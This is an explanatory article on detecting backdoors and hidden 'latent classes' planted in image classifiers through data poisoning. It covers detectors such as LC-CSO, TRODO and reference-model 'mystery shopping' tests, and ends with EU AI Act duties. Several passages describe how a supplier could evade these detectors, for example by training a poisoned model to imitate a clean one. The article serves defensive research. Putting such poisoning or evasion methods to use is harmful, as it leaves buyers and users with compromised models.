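The test reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05. With nine classes, this requires the largest margin to be above the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution. On CIFAR-10, the test detected the backdoor and named the right target class in 77% to 100% of the backdoored networks, depending on the trigger. It wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean networks. On the same triggers, Neural Cleanse's detection rate ranged from 33% to 100%, and it wrongly flagged 43% of the clean networks.

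### Searching at right angles to the known classes

Both methods can also mistake a distinctive class for a poisoned one. A clean classifier may give "sheep" a very large margin because sheep look unlike the other animals. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, 2025) proposed removing each class's own features from the search, so that any remaining score must come from something else. They introduced this for trigger backdoors and later adapted it to their latent-class attack.

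Their argument again uses a linear classifier. Suppose the weights of an unpoisoned class $k$ are a sum of its own training samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each multiplied by some number $\gamma_i \geq 0$:

$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i$$

The search looks for a direction $d$ of length 1 that gives class $k$ the highest score $w_k \cdot d$, but it may only use directions at right angles to every $x_i$. Each product $x_i \cdot d$ is then 0, so

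$$w_k \cdot d = \sum_i \gamma_i (x_i \cdot d) = 0$$

The weights of a poisoned class $t$ have an additional part $b$, which comes from the mislabelled samples:

$$w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i + b$$

The restriction removes the sum as before. It also removes any part of $b$ that is a linear combination of the clean samples, which leaves a remainder $b_\perp$. The score is highest in the direction of $b_\perp$, where it equals the remainder's length, $\lVert b_\perp \rVert$. This is above zero unless $b$ is itself a linear combination of the clean samples. Yang and colleagues used $b$ for a sample with a trigger, but the algebra is the same when $b$ is a weighted sum of the mislabelled cat samples.

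### An example in three dimensions

Suppose every input consists of three numbers. Samples of class 1 are at (1, 0, 0) and samples of class 2 at (0, 1, 0). An attacker has added a latent class at (0, 0, 1) under label 1. The clean model has weights $w_1 = (3, 0, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 3, 0)$, while the poisoned one has $w_1 = (3, 0, 3)$ and the same $w_2$. The scores for classes 1 and 2 are:

| Input | Clean model | Poisoned model |
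|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), class 1 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| (0, 1, 0), class 2 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| (0, 0, 1), latent class | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

The buyer has samples of only the first two kinds, and both models treat them identically. In the clean model, an unrestricted search over inputs of length 1 finds a highest score of 3 for each class. In the poisoned model, it finds 4.2 for class 1 and 3 for class 2, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

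The restricted search is limited to directions at right angles to both known classes, which leaves only the third axis. In the clean model, both classes score 0 along that axis, so softmax gives each a probability of 50%. In the poisoned model, class 1 scores 3, which gives it a probability of 95%. The buyer has found the latent class and its label without seeing a sample of it.

Real models don't separate classes this neatly. If the latent samples were at (0.8, 0, 0.6), closer to class 1, the restriction would leave only the 0.6, for a score of 1.8 and a probability of 86%. A latent class that resembles its target is therefore harder to find, though a clean model may already give many of that class's images the target label.

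Training also lowers the other classes' scores for mislabelled samples, which the example leaves out. Class 2 might end up with a weight of −3 on the third axis, and it would then score 3 at (0, 0, −1). This is not a problem in a network that replaces negative features with 0, because no input can produce a negative feature.

Requiring a strict right angle is also impractical with real data. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so 5,000 varied dog pictures would normally leave no direction at right angles to all of them. The practical method therefore penalises similarity to the known classes instead of forbidding it.

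### From right angles to a penalty

LC-CSO, Yang and colleagues' detector for latent classes, divides the network into two parts. The first, $S_a$, contains the layers up to the last convolutional layer and turns an image into features. The second, $S_b$, turns those features into class scores.

A picture of a dog also contains straw and sky, so the method first works out which features identify the class. For each class $k$ it learns a mask $v_k$, with one value between 0 and 1 for every feature, by minimising

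$$\sum_{x} \left[ \mathcal{L}\big(S_b(S_a(x) \odot v_k), k\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(S_b(S_a(x) \odot (1 - v_k)), k\big) \right]$$

over the 30 clean images of the class. The first loss is small if the network still recognises a dog from the features that the mask keeps. The second is large if it fails to recognise one from the features that the mask removes. The average of the masked features over the 30 images is the class's centroid, $\mu_k$.

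The search then looks for an image $z$ that resembles none of the centroids. Its alignment penalty is

$$C(z) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \max\left(0, \; \frac{S_a(z) \cdot \mu_k}{\lVert S_a(z) \rVert \, \lVert \mu_k \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the centroid. An ordinary dog picture with similarities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to the dog, horse and sheep centroids would have a penalty of 0.4. An odd image with similarities of 0.3, −0.2 and 0 would have a penalty of 0.1, because the formula counts negative values as 0. Without that rule, a search could offset a strong resemblance to dogs by making the image as unlike a sheep as possible.

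The original method penalised only the features of the class it was testing. LC-CSO penalises the features of all known classes because its search does not pick a label in advance. If it penalised only dog features, it could return an ordinary horse.

An image that resembles nothing is easy to find, so the classifier must also be sure of its label. The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

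$$H(z) = -\sum_{k} p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$$

In the three-dimensional example, the entropy on the third axis is 0.69 in the clean model and 0.19 in the poisoned one. The search minimises the sum

$$C(z) + \beta H(z)$$

with $\beta = 0.0005$. The entropy for nine classes is at most $\log 9$, about 2.2, so the second term never adds more than 0.0011. The search is therefore mainly about avoiding known features, and confidence matters more in the step that follows.

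### Choosing among 64 searches

A single search can get stuck at a poor result, so LC-CSO runs 64 of them from different random images. It discards every result whose top probability is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ and takes the lowest penalty among the rest:

$$q = \min_{m \,:\, \text{top probability} \,\geq\, \tau_{\text{conf}}} C(z_m)$$

If $q$ is below a second threshold, $\tau_{\text{cso}}$, the method reports a latent class, and the label of that one image is its estimate of the target class. If no result is confident enough, the model passes. Here are four invented results for the stable yard:

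| Search | Alignment penalty | Top probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 52% | horse |
| 2 | 0.11 | 97% | dog |
| 3 | 0.19 | 95% | dog |
| 4 | 0.34 | 99% | sheep |

With a confidence threshold of 90% and a penalty threshold of 0.15, the method drops the first search for lack of confidence. Of the remaining searches, the second has the lowest penalty, 0.11. This is below the threshold, so the model is suspect and the target class is "dog". Yang and colleagues give no values for either threshold, so a buyer would have to find suitable ones, for example by training comparison models.

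The result also depends on how well the 30 images cover each class. If 5% of the dogs in a clean training set are hairless breeds, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 checked images shows one. The search may then find an image that looks like a hairless dog, has little in common with the other dogs, and still gets a confident "dog", in which case a supplier who did nothing wrong would fail the test.

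### A picture of the hidden class

The buyer can look at the image the search found, but it will probably look like static, because searches that change pixels directly tend to produce fine patterns that affect the network but mean nothing to a person.

LC-CSO therefore has a second stage that builds the image from waves. Any picture is a sum of light-and-dark waves of different widths and directions, and a Fourier transform converts between pixels and the strengths $s$ of these waves. The search now adjusts the strengths:

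$$z = \sigma\big(\text{FFT}^{-1}(s \odot \kappa)\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\max(\rho, \, 1/32)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\text{FFT}^{-1}$ converts the waves back to pixels, $\sigma$ keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ is the number of waves per pixel. The factor $\kappa$ weakens fine waves. If $\alpha$ is 1, a wave as wide as a 32-pixel image has a factor of 32, and one that repeats every two pixels has a factor of 2. The same change in strength has 16 times as much effect on the broad wave, so the search mostly produces large shapes, although its goal stays the same.

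For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues show one such picture for every pair of latent and target class. Models with aeroplanes as the latent class often produced cross-shaped figures like a fuselage and wings. Others produced cat-like faces, antlers, green frog-like textures and triangular sails. The researchers point out that these are not recovered training images. They also knew which class to look for, so a fairer test would ask people who don't know the latent class to name it from the picture.

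Even a rough picture would help with the hairless dogs. The buyer could use it to guess what to photograph next, then run a few real photographs of cats through the model to see directly which label it gives them.

### What an AUC of 0.5 means here

Yang and colleagues compared LC-CSO with Neural Cleanse and MM-BD on the 90 attacked and ten clean models from each dataset. The first two columns of numbers are ROC AUCs:

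| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Targets named correctly, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-CSO | 0.89 | 0.77 | 80 and 69 of 90 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 | 54 and 32 of 90 |
| MM-BD | 0.58 | 0.60 | 52 and 54 of 90 |

An AUC of 0.5 normally means guessing, which would make the two older detectors almost useless. But the researchers counted an attacked model as detected only if the detector also named the right target class. Consider a detector that flags models at random and names one of the nine classes at random. If it flags a share $F$ of the clean models, it also flags a share $F$ of the attacked ones, but names the right target for only a ninth of those. Its AUC is the area under the line $F/9$:

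$$\int_0^1 \frac{F}{9} \, dF = \frac{1}{18} \approx 0.06$$

A score of 0.5 could instead come from a detector that always names the right target but cannot tell attacked models from clean ones. If a wrongly named target earns no credit at any threshold, a detector that names the target correctly in a share $r$ of the attacked models has an AUC of at most $r$. The last column of the table follows from this bound. A detector that guessed the target would name about ten of the 90 correctly.

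Neural Cleanse and MM-BD therefore detect something even when there is no trigger to find. They may be reacting to class size, since the target class in each attacked CIFAR-10 model was twice as large as every other class. Wang and colleagues warn that a severely unbalanced training set can cause overfitting like that of a backdoor and lead MM-BD to raise false alarms. The ten clean models had classes of equal size, so the experiment can't show whether the detectors reacted to the hidden class or to the target class's larger size.

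Testing LC-CSO on a clean model trained on twice as many dog pictures as horse or sheep pictures would settle this, but nobody has published that test. In theory, LC-CSO should pass the model, because the extra dog pictures add no features that the checked ones lack.

### Which parts of the method matter

Yang and colleagues also varied two parts of LC-CSO on CIFAR-10. The original method compared $z$ with each clean image separately and averaged the results. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.89 for centroids. They suggest that the separate comparisons penalise known features too heavily. If $z$ has a similarity of 0.4 to one dog picture and −0.4 to another, counting the negative value as 0 and averaging gives a penalty of 0.2. The centroid of the two pictures has a similarity of about 0, so it adds no penalty.

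The weight of the entropy term had a modest effect:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The method works fairly well without an entropy term, presumably because the decision rule discards uncertain results anyway. The researchers say they chose a weight of 0.0005 for the term because it led to the lowest alignment penalties, a criterion that a buyer could also apply. That weight also gave the highest AUC on the models used for the headline result.

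With only ten clean models, these differences are also uncertain. A false alarm on one clean model raises the measured false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points. Even if a detector raised no alarm on any of the ten, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. That is a wide range for a buyer who wants to reject a supplier's work based on the result.

### Smaller doses and informed attackers

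All the attacked CIFAR-10 models had a poisoning rate of 11.1%. Results for triggers suggest that a lower rate would make the attack harder to detect. In 2025 experiments, Yang and colleagues added the penalty on known features to MM-BD and tested it on a trigger that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. The combined detector caught 88% of networks poisoned at a rate of 10%, but only 36% of those poisoned at 1%. The trigger still succeeded more than 99% of the time at the lower rate.

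The type of network may matter too. The same detector caught 92% to 96% of ResNet-18 networks with a small patch as the trigger, but 78% of vision transformers, a newer design. LC-CSO has been tested only on two ResNets, with images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Its lower AUC on Tiny-ImageNet may partly reflect the attack's lower success rate there, but it might also mean that the method works less well on larger and more varied images.

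No test of LC-CSO has involved an attacker who knows how it works, but the 2025 paper includes two informative tests on trigger backdoors. In the first, the attacker made the trigger from the target class's own features by blending pieces of a dog's face into other pictures and labelling the results "dog". A penalty on dog features should hide such a trigger from the search, but the detector still caught 90% to 100% of the networks, depending on how strong the blend was.

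The second attacker controlled the training process. They trained another network to distinguish poisoned features from clean ones, and trained the classifier alongside it to make the two indistinguishable. MM-BD alone detected none of these backdoors, and the version with the penalty detected 40%.

Someone who can only add mislabelled images could still pick a latent class close to the target or use a few hundred images instead of 5,000. A supplier who trains the model could also reward the network for giving cats the same features as dogs. If that succeeded completely, LC-CSO would have no direction to find.

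### Starting from images outside the domain

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2024), also search outside the declared domain, but they begin with real images. Their method, TRODO, takes pictures that don't belong to any declared class and changes each of them slightly to raise the classifier's top probability. The suspicion score is the average rise:

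$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \max_k p_k(x_i^*) - \max_k p_k(x_i) \right]$$

Here $x_i$ is an outside picture and $x_i^*$ is the same picture after the change. The idea is that a backdoor creates "blind spots", regions where the classifier confidently accepts inputs unlike its clean training data. A small change can push an outside picture into such a region, so the score should rise further in a model with a backdoor than in a clean one. The researchers first train a clean classifier on other data to decide how large a change to allow and how large a rise is suspicious.

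TRODO makes the outside images by heavily distorting the buyer's clean pictures, or pictures from Tiny-ImageNet if the buyer has none. In tests with equal numbers of clean and attacked networks, it classified an average of 90.7% of the networks correctly across five datasets with the buyer's pictures, and 79.4% without them. MM-BD reached 79.3% on the same networks. On the most recent round of TrojAI, a harder public benchmark, TRODO's accuracy was 61.3%.

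The scan's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of outside pictures. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was 96.8% with STL-10, a collection of similar objects and animals, and 78.7% with pictures of clothes. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that similar pictures lie closer to the boundary of what the classifier accepts, so a small change is more likely to push them across it. They also tested the scan on networks that attackers had trained to evade it, and its average accuracy fell by 4 to 12 percentage points.

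These figures aren't comparable with the AUCs for LC-CSO, since TRODO does not have to identify the target class and all of its tests used triggers. A trigger also suits the method because it is a small change that works on many pictures, while turning a distorted horse into a cat takes a much larger change.

For a latent class, the score could even make a poisoned model look safer than a clean one. Suppose the outside pictures include cats. A clean stable-yard classifier might give one cat picture a top probability of 45%, and a small change to the picture might raise this by 25 points, to 70%. A classifier trained on cats labelled "dog" might already give the unaltered picture 97% for "dog", so the change could add at most 3 points. The buyer would learn more from that 97% than from the score.

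## An authority that tests a supplier's model for hidden classes

A tester who chose a model's training data can find out what an honestly trained version would look like, unlike someone who has only the finished model. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, describe a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models to order. The authority sends the company a dataset and exact training instructions, receives a classifier, and checks whether the company secretly added out-of-domain samples under one of the labels.

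Repeating the same training does not always produce the same network, partly because many processors work in parallel and small numerical differences build up. The authority therefore cannot rely on repeating the training and comparing the two networks number by number. Berta and colleagues assume that a supplier cannot guarantee an exact repeat, or can do so only at a high cost. A dishonest supplier can therefore try to hide a backdoor within the normal variation between honest models.

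The scenario is a proposal. The researchers trained all the models themselves and did not test a real company.

### The same poison under two names

Berta and colleagues define a semantic backdoor by its training set. A malicious supplier adds a set $B$ of samples to the clean data, all with the target label and all from a source the supplier chooses. The supplier has a reason to pick samples unlike anything in the clean data, because an overlap would lower the model's accuracy on its declared task.

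The term "semantic backdoor" predates Berta and colleagues' work and usually has a broader meaning. In earlier work, the triggers included green cars and cars with racing stripes. A green car still belongs to the class "car", so giving it another declared label is closed-set mislabelling. Berta and colleagues' samples belong to none of the declared classes.

Berta and colleagues' poisoned training set has the same form as the one in the latent-class attack, which Yang and colleagues presented as new in June 2026. Yang and colleagues say that earlier semantic backdoors, unlike their attack, still need a trigger when the model is in use. They do not cite Berta and colleagues' version, which needs no trigger. They therefore gave a new name to an existing attack. A latent class is also the narrower idea, since $B$ may mix several undeclared classes and a supplier may poison several labels at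 once.

The later paper's main advance is its detector, LC-CSO, which needs no reference models or training data. Yang and colleagues also tried every pair of latent and target classes, whereas Berta and colleagues chose pairs at random.

The earlier experiments provide two measurements that the later ones lack. To poison a CIFAR-10 classifier, Berta and colleagues added all the training images from one CIFAR-100 superclass, a group of five related classes such as fruit and vegetables. A superclass has 2,500 training images, so the poisoning rate was about 5%, less than half the rate in the latent-class experiment. The average attack success rate was still 90%, and the poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on the declared classes. The two experiments used different images, but this result makes it less likely that the attack needs a rate as high as 11.1%.

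They had excluded the outside class that a clean model was most likely to assign to the target. Clean models gave the same outside images the target label only about as often as chance, so nearly all of the 90% is due to the poison.

As a side effect, many of their poisoned models assigned outside images in general to the target class more often, including kinds that were not in the training data. A stable-yard classifier trained on cats labelled "dog" might also label foxes and wheelbarrows "dog" more often. A tester could look for this by showing the model a wide assortment of pictures, but would need clean models for comparison, because clean models also assign far more outside images to some classes than to others.

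### Reference models and a threshold

The authority first trains a pool of reference models, half clean and half poisoned. Berta and colleagues used 14 of each. The authority trains the clean models according to the instructions sent to the supplier, varying only the random seeds that set the network's starting values and the order of the training data. For each poisoned model, it picks a label and adds outside images of its own choice, since it doesn't know which images the supplier might have used.

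It then needs a measure of how much two models differ. The one that worked best compares their class scores for the same input. If $z$ and $z'$ are the two lists of scores, the distance is

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z' \rVert}$$

Suppose one clean stable-yard model gives a dog picture scores of 9, 2 and 1 for dog, horse and sheep, and another gives it 8, 3 and 1. The cosine distance between the two sets of scores is about 0.01. For a cat picture, a clean model might give scores of 2, 3 and 1 and a poisoned one 8, 2 and 1, a distance of about 0.26.

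The authority repeats this for a set of inputs and uses the standard deviation of the distances as the distance between the two models. For a given average, the standard deviation is larger when the differences are concentrated in a few inputs. If two models differ by 0.01 on nine inputs and by 0.26 on a tenth, the average is 0.035 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. If they differ by 0.035 on all ten, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.

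A model's suspicion score is the median of its distances to the clean reference models. The authority calls a model poisoned if its score is above a threshold, which it chooses with Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of poisoned models caught} + \text{share of clean models passed} - 1$$

A perfect threshold has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, the share classified correctly is $(J+1)/2$.

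Suppose four clean models score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.15, and four poisoned ones score 0.14, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.17 passes every clean model and catches three of the poisoned ones, so J is 0.75. A threshold of 0.13 catches every poisoned model but flags one clean model, so J is also 0.75. Berta and colleagues' rule for ties selects the higher threshold, which favours the supplier here. An authority that worried more about missed backdoors could use a measure that penalises them more heavily than J does.

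### Which inputs to compare the models on

The simplest inputs are the images in the ordinary test set, which contains only declared classes. An accuracy test on these images would miss the cats because it uses only the top label. The authority instead compares all the class scores with those of its clean models, and checks whether the differences are larger than the normal variation between training runs.

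The authority can also alter each test image slightly to make the model more likely to misclassify it. Berta and colleagues take ten small steps in the direction that most raises the loss, changing each pixel value by at most a tenth of its range. Two models that respond alike to the original image may respond differently to the altered one.

The authority can also generate inputs from the suspect model itself. For a class $y$, the program starts with the features $h$ of a real training picture and searches for features $\hat{h}$ that minimise

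$$\gamma \cos(h, \hat{h}) - p_y(\hat{h})$$

The first term is the cosine similarity to the real picture, weighted by $\gamma = 0.1$, and the second is the probability of class $y$. The search favours features that the model confidently assigns to the class but that differ from those of the real example. A second program then trains a small image-generating network to draw a picture with those features. The network's pictures look more natural than those made by adjusting pixels directly.

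In one model with fruit and vegetables hidden in the "horse" class, the generated "horse" pictures looked like fruit. The poisoned model confidently labels such a picture "horse", but a clean model was not trained to do so, so their scores differ widely. The authority generates ten pictures per class and replaces any for which the suspect model gives the intended class a probability below 50%.

Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority order a model with adversarial training. In this training, a program alters each image within a small limit to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network trains on the altered image. With a limit of 4/255, no pixel value changes by more than 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

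Adversarial training helps because models trained in the ordinary way vary widely, which makes a backdoor's effect harder to see. Berta and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing only a network's starting values greatly changed the boundaries between its classes. Adversarial training teaches each network to give the same label throughout a small region around each training image, which probably makes models without a backdoor more alike. The researchers offer no formal explanation, and their evidence for recommending adversarial training is that it improved detection overall.

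### How often the test was right

The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. Berta and colleagues judged each of the 28 models in a pool with a threshold based on the other 27. The table gives Youden's J after ordinary training and after adversarial training with the 4/255 limit:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial |
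|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Altered test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random static | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP, best version | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last three rows list existing methods. ModelDiff measures the similarity of two models, so Berta and colleagues could use it with their own reference pool. SCALE-UP looks for inputs whose labels stay the same when their pixel values change. K-Arm, like Neural Cleanse, searches for a small trigger, which a semantic backdoor doesn't have. Another detector, DFTND, classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean because its highest suspicion score was 14.22, below the alarm threshold of 100.

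The comparison favours the new method, because most rival detectors were not designed for semantic backdoors and do not use clean reference models. It still shows that a standard backdoor scan would probably miss this kind of attack.

A J of 1.00 means that all 28 models were classified correctly. With so few models, the true value could be as low as 0.80, at 95% confidence. The researchers tried 100 combinations of inputs, distance measures and ways of combining distances, and chose one partly by its results on these same pools, so the figures may be a little too high. Results on other types of network are reassuring, though. With ordinary test images, J was 1.00 for a WideResNet and a vision transformer, and 0.86 for a ConvNeXt.

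If few suppliers cheat, most of the suppliers a test flags can be honest, even when the test has a high J. A test with a J of 0.86 might catch 13 of 14 poisoned models and wrongly flag one of 14 clean ones. If an authority tested 100 suppliers and one was dishonest, it would probably catch that one but also flag about seven honest suppliers. The authority would therefore need further evidence before naming anyone.

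One dataset resembles the access-control case. Berta and colleagues trained networks to recognise 100 people from the VGGFace2 collection. They poisoned the training data of some networks by labelling a stranger's pictures with one of the 100 names, and kept back a tenth of the stranger's pictures for testing. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, and the networks were 96% accurate on average. The experiment by Chen and colleagues with five copies of one photograph did not show whether a network would accept new pictures of a stranger. The networks in this experiment did, although the stranger had many more than five pictures in the training data, and the new ones came from the same collection.

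Detection was much less reliable on these networks. J was 0.07 with generated images, 0.50 with ordinary test images and 0.71 with the training images. Even with the training images, the test misclassified four of the 28 networks. The researchers suggest that the lack of adversarial training may explain the poor result for generated images, but they did not test this. An authority can use its own reference pool to measure which inputs work best before it judges a supplier.

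When Berta and colleagues poisoned all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, the test became easier, and J was 1.00 with every kind of input except random static. SODA, a detector made for semantic backdoors, did poorly because it looks for one class that stands out from the others. Its J was 0.14 after ordinary training and 0.21 after adversarial training.

### A supplier that knows the test

A supplier that knows the method can train a poisoned model to imitate a clean one. It first trains an honest model on the authority's data. Starting from a copy of that model, it then trains on the poisoned data with the loss

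$$\alpha \left(-\log p_y(x)\right) + (1 - \alpha) \, d(x)$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance between the two models' scores. The second term applies only to the authority's own images. For outside images the supplier uses only the first term, which teaches the network the target label. A small $\alpha$ gives more weight to imitation, which hides the backdoor better but also makes it less likely to work.

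Berta and colleagues tested 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette models; 15 of the poisoned models used this disguise. With 180 reference models, J was 0.72 for generated images and 0.48 for ordinary test images. With 28 reference models, the figures were 0.68 and 0.39. ULP, the best existing detector they tried on these models, reached 0.28.

Ordinary test images had given a perfect result on Imagenette when no supplier used the disguise. They do much worse here because the supplier trained the model to match a clean one on that kind of image. The imitation has less effect on the generated images, which lie outside the authority's dataset. The researchers therefore recommend generated images overall, even though ordinary test images catch more of the suppliers that don't use the disguise. With generated images, an authority could usually detect disguised models even if it had set its threshold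 using a reference pool that contained none.

A more determined supplier could generate such images from its own model and add them to the imitation. Berta and colleagues did not try this, and they say someone may find a better way to evade the test.

A supplier could also recognize a test order and deliver a model without hidden classes. An order to train a network on CIFAR-10 would look like research or an inspection, so the authority would need an unfamiliar dataset and a believable cover story. Berta and colleagues say that the testing task has to stay secret, and that subcontractors would probably place the orders. Even if the test stayed secret, a supplier that poisons only one particular customer's models would pass, because the authority examines only its own order.

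Building the reference pool takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. The authority has to build it only once per task, since it can send the same secret task to many suppliers. In an experiment with up to 40 models of each kind, adding models improved performance noticeably only while the pool was very small.

A suspicious result does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. A supplier that saved money by training for fewer passes than agreed, or ignored part of the instructions, could also get a high score. Berta and colleagues reply that customers would want to know about this too. But failing to train a model as agreed is a different accusation from planting a backdoor, and the authority would need more evidence to determine which had happened.

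### Who could have added the samples

Berta and colleagues suspect the supplier. They argue that a third party could hardly carry out the attack by publishing poisoned data, because the samples from outside the classifier's domain have nothing to do with the customer's task. A company collecting pictures of horses, for example, is unlikely to collect pictures of fruit. The supplier is also the only possible suspect in their scenario, because the authority itself provides clean data.

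Yang and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that modern training sets are too large to inspect fully. They don't specify who adds the latent class. In their earlier work on triggers, they assume an attacker who can poison the training set but can't access the training process, which rules out a supplier that trains the model.

Neither paper tests its assumption, but the chance that inspection works is easy to calculate. If a share $q$ of the pictures under one label are outsiders, a random sample of $n$ pictures misses all of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. Fruit made up about a third of the poisoned "horse" class in Berta and colleagues' experiment, so a random sample of ten pictures from that class would miss it less than 2% of the time. In the latent-class experiment the share was half. With shares this large, an inspector can check a small sample instead of the whole dataset.

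If outsiders make up 1% of a label's pictures, a sample of 100 misses them 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 300 pictures per label. A classifier with ten labels would therefore need 3,000 pictures, and one with a thousand labels would need 300,000. This makes Yang and colleagues' concern most convincing when outsiders are a small share of a large dataset, but nobody has shown that their attack works with so small a share.

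Berta and colleagues' argument is strongest when a person selects the data. It is weaker when a program collects pictures and takes the labels from the source, as in the web search that filed a cartoon character under "jasmine". An attacker can add unrelated pictures even more easily by buying an expired internet domain that a dataset still points to, because a new picture at the old address keeps the old label. If the dataset stores a checksum for each image, anyone downloading it can detect the switch, and a search engine that analyses picture content may never return an unrelated image.

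A third possible attacker is an insider who can write labels, like the one at a face-recognition operator, and who doesn't need to control training. At the doses tested so far, a supplier or an insider is the most plausible attacker. An outsider is more plausible when a company trains on a large, automatically collected dataset that nobody samples.

The choice of test depends on who might have put the cats in the training data. A mystery order tests only what the supplier does with clean data. If the cats are already in the customer's own "dog" folder, an honest supplier can follow every instruction and still deliver a poisoned model. A detector that examines the finished model, such as LC-CSO, can look for a hidden cat class regardless of who added the cats.

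### What EU law makes a supplier declare

The AI Act of 2024, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates the statement of a system's purpose and the data used to develop the system. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as "high-risk". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and delayed these duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need to follow were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

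The new dates depend on the type of system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union's amending text generally exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

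The duties fall mainly on the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the term includes a company that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own name. A business that orders a classifier from a training service and sells it under its own name is therefore the provider, even if the training service secretly added the cats.

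Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Together these documents declare the domain in writing, but they can contradict each other. If the manual for the stable-yard classifier says "dogs, horses and sheep in daylight" but the brochure says "recognises every animal in your yard", both are part of its stated purpose.

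Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the classifier's purpose and the accuracy and robustness found in testing. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, specify the input data. A provider could meet the input data requirement by listing the classes and camera conditions. The article doesn't require a list of undeclared inputs that the classifier accepts.

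Article 10 requires providers to manage where the data comes from and how people label and clean it. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. A cat labelled "dog" is an error by this standard, whether the mislabelling was accidental or deliberate. The 2026 amendment moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to correct bias out of Article 10 but kept these quality criteria.

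Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The amendment did not change Article 15, but a new paragraph in Article 42 allows a high-risk system to satisfy its cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

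The duty in Article 15 concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system. That fits an outsider who publishes bad data, and probably a training contractor who secretly adds samples. It fits less well if the provider itself plants the backdoor. In that case, the data rules in Article 10 seem a better basis for a complaint.

Both uses that Yang and colleagues suggest for their attack may fall outside these duties. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exclude most friend-or-foe classifiers. Among biometric systems, the high-risk list covers remote identification, which the Act defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The list excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be. A door-entry system that compares an employee's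 face with the picture linked to their badge would normally be exempt.

### Whether anyone has to test with cats

The Act does not expressly require a provider to test a classifier on inputs from outside its declared classes. Article 9 requires testing to show that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose. For the stable yard classifier, a test on only dogs, horses and sheep could meet this requirement, depending on how the provider words the purpose.

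Providers must also assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An authority could argue that this includes an intruder showing a camera an unexpected object, but the definition doesn't mention undeclared classes. It hardly covers a cat walking past the camera, since no person is misusing the system.

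The wording of the purpose can lead to a stricter result. If an access-control system is supposed to admit staff and refuse everyone else, refusing strangers is part of its intended purpose, even though strangers are not on its list of people. A provider that tested it only on staff would not have shown that it works. But a test with a thousand random strangers would probably miss a backdoor that admits one particular person.

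Article 15 could also lead to a search for latent classes, since it requires measures to detect poisoning where appropriate. It does not set a method or a required level of detection. Future technical standards could specify a method, but the evidence for LC-CSO and mystery orders comes from small image sets, which is a weak basis for a legal requirement.

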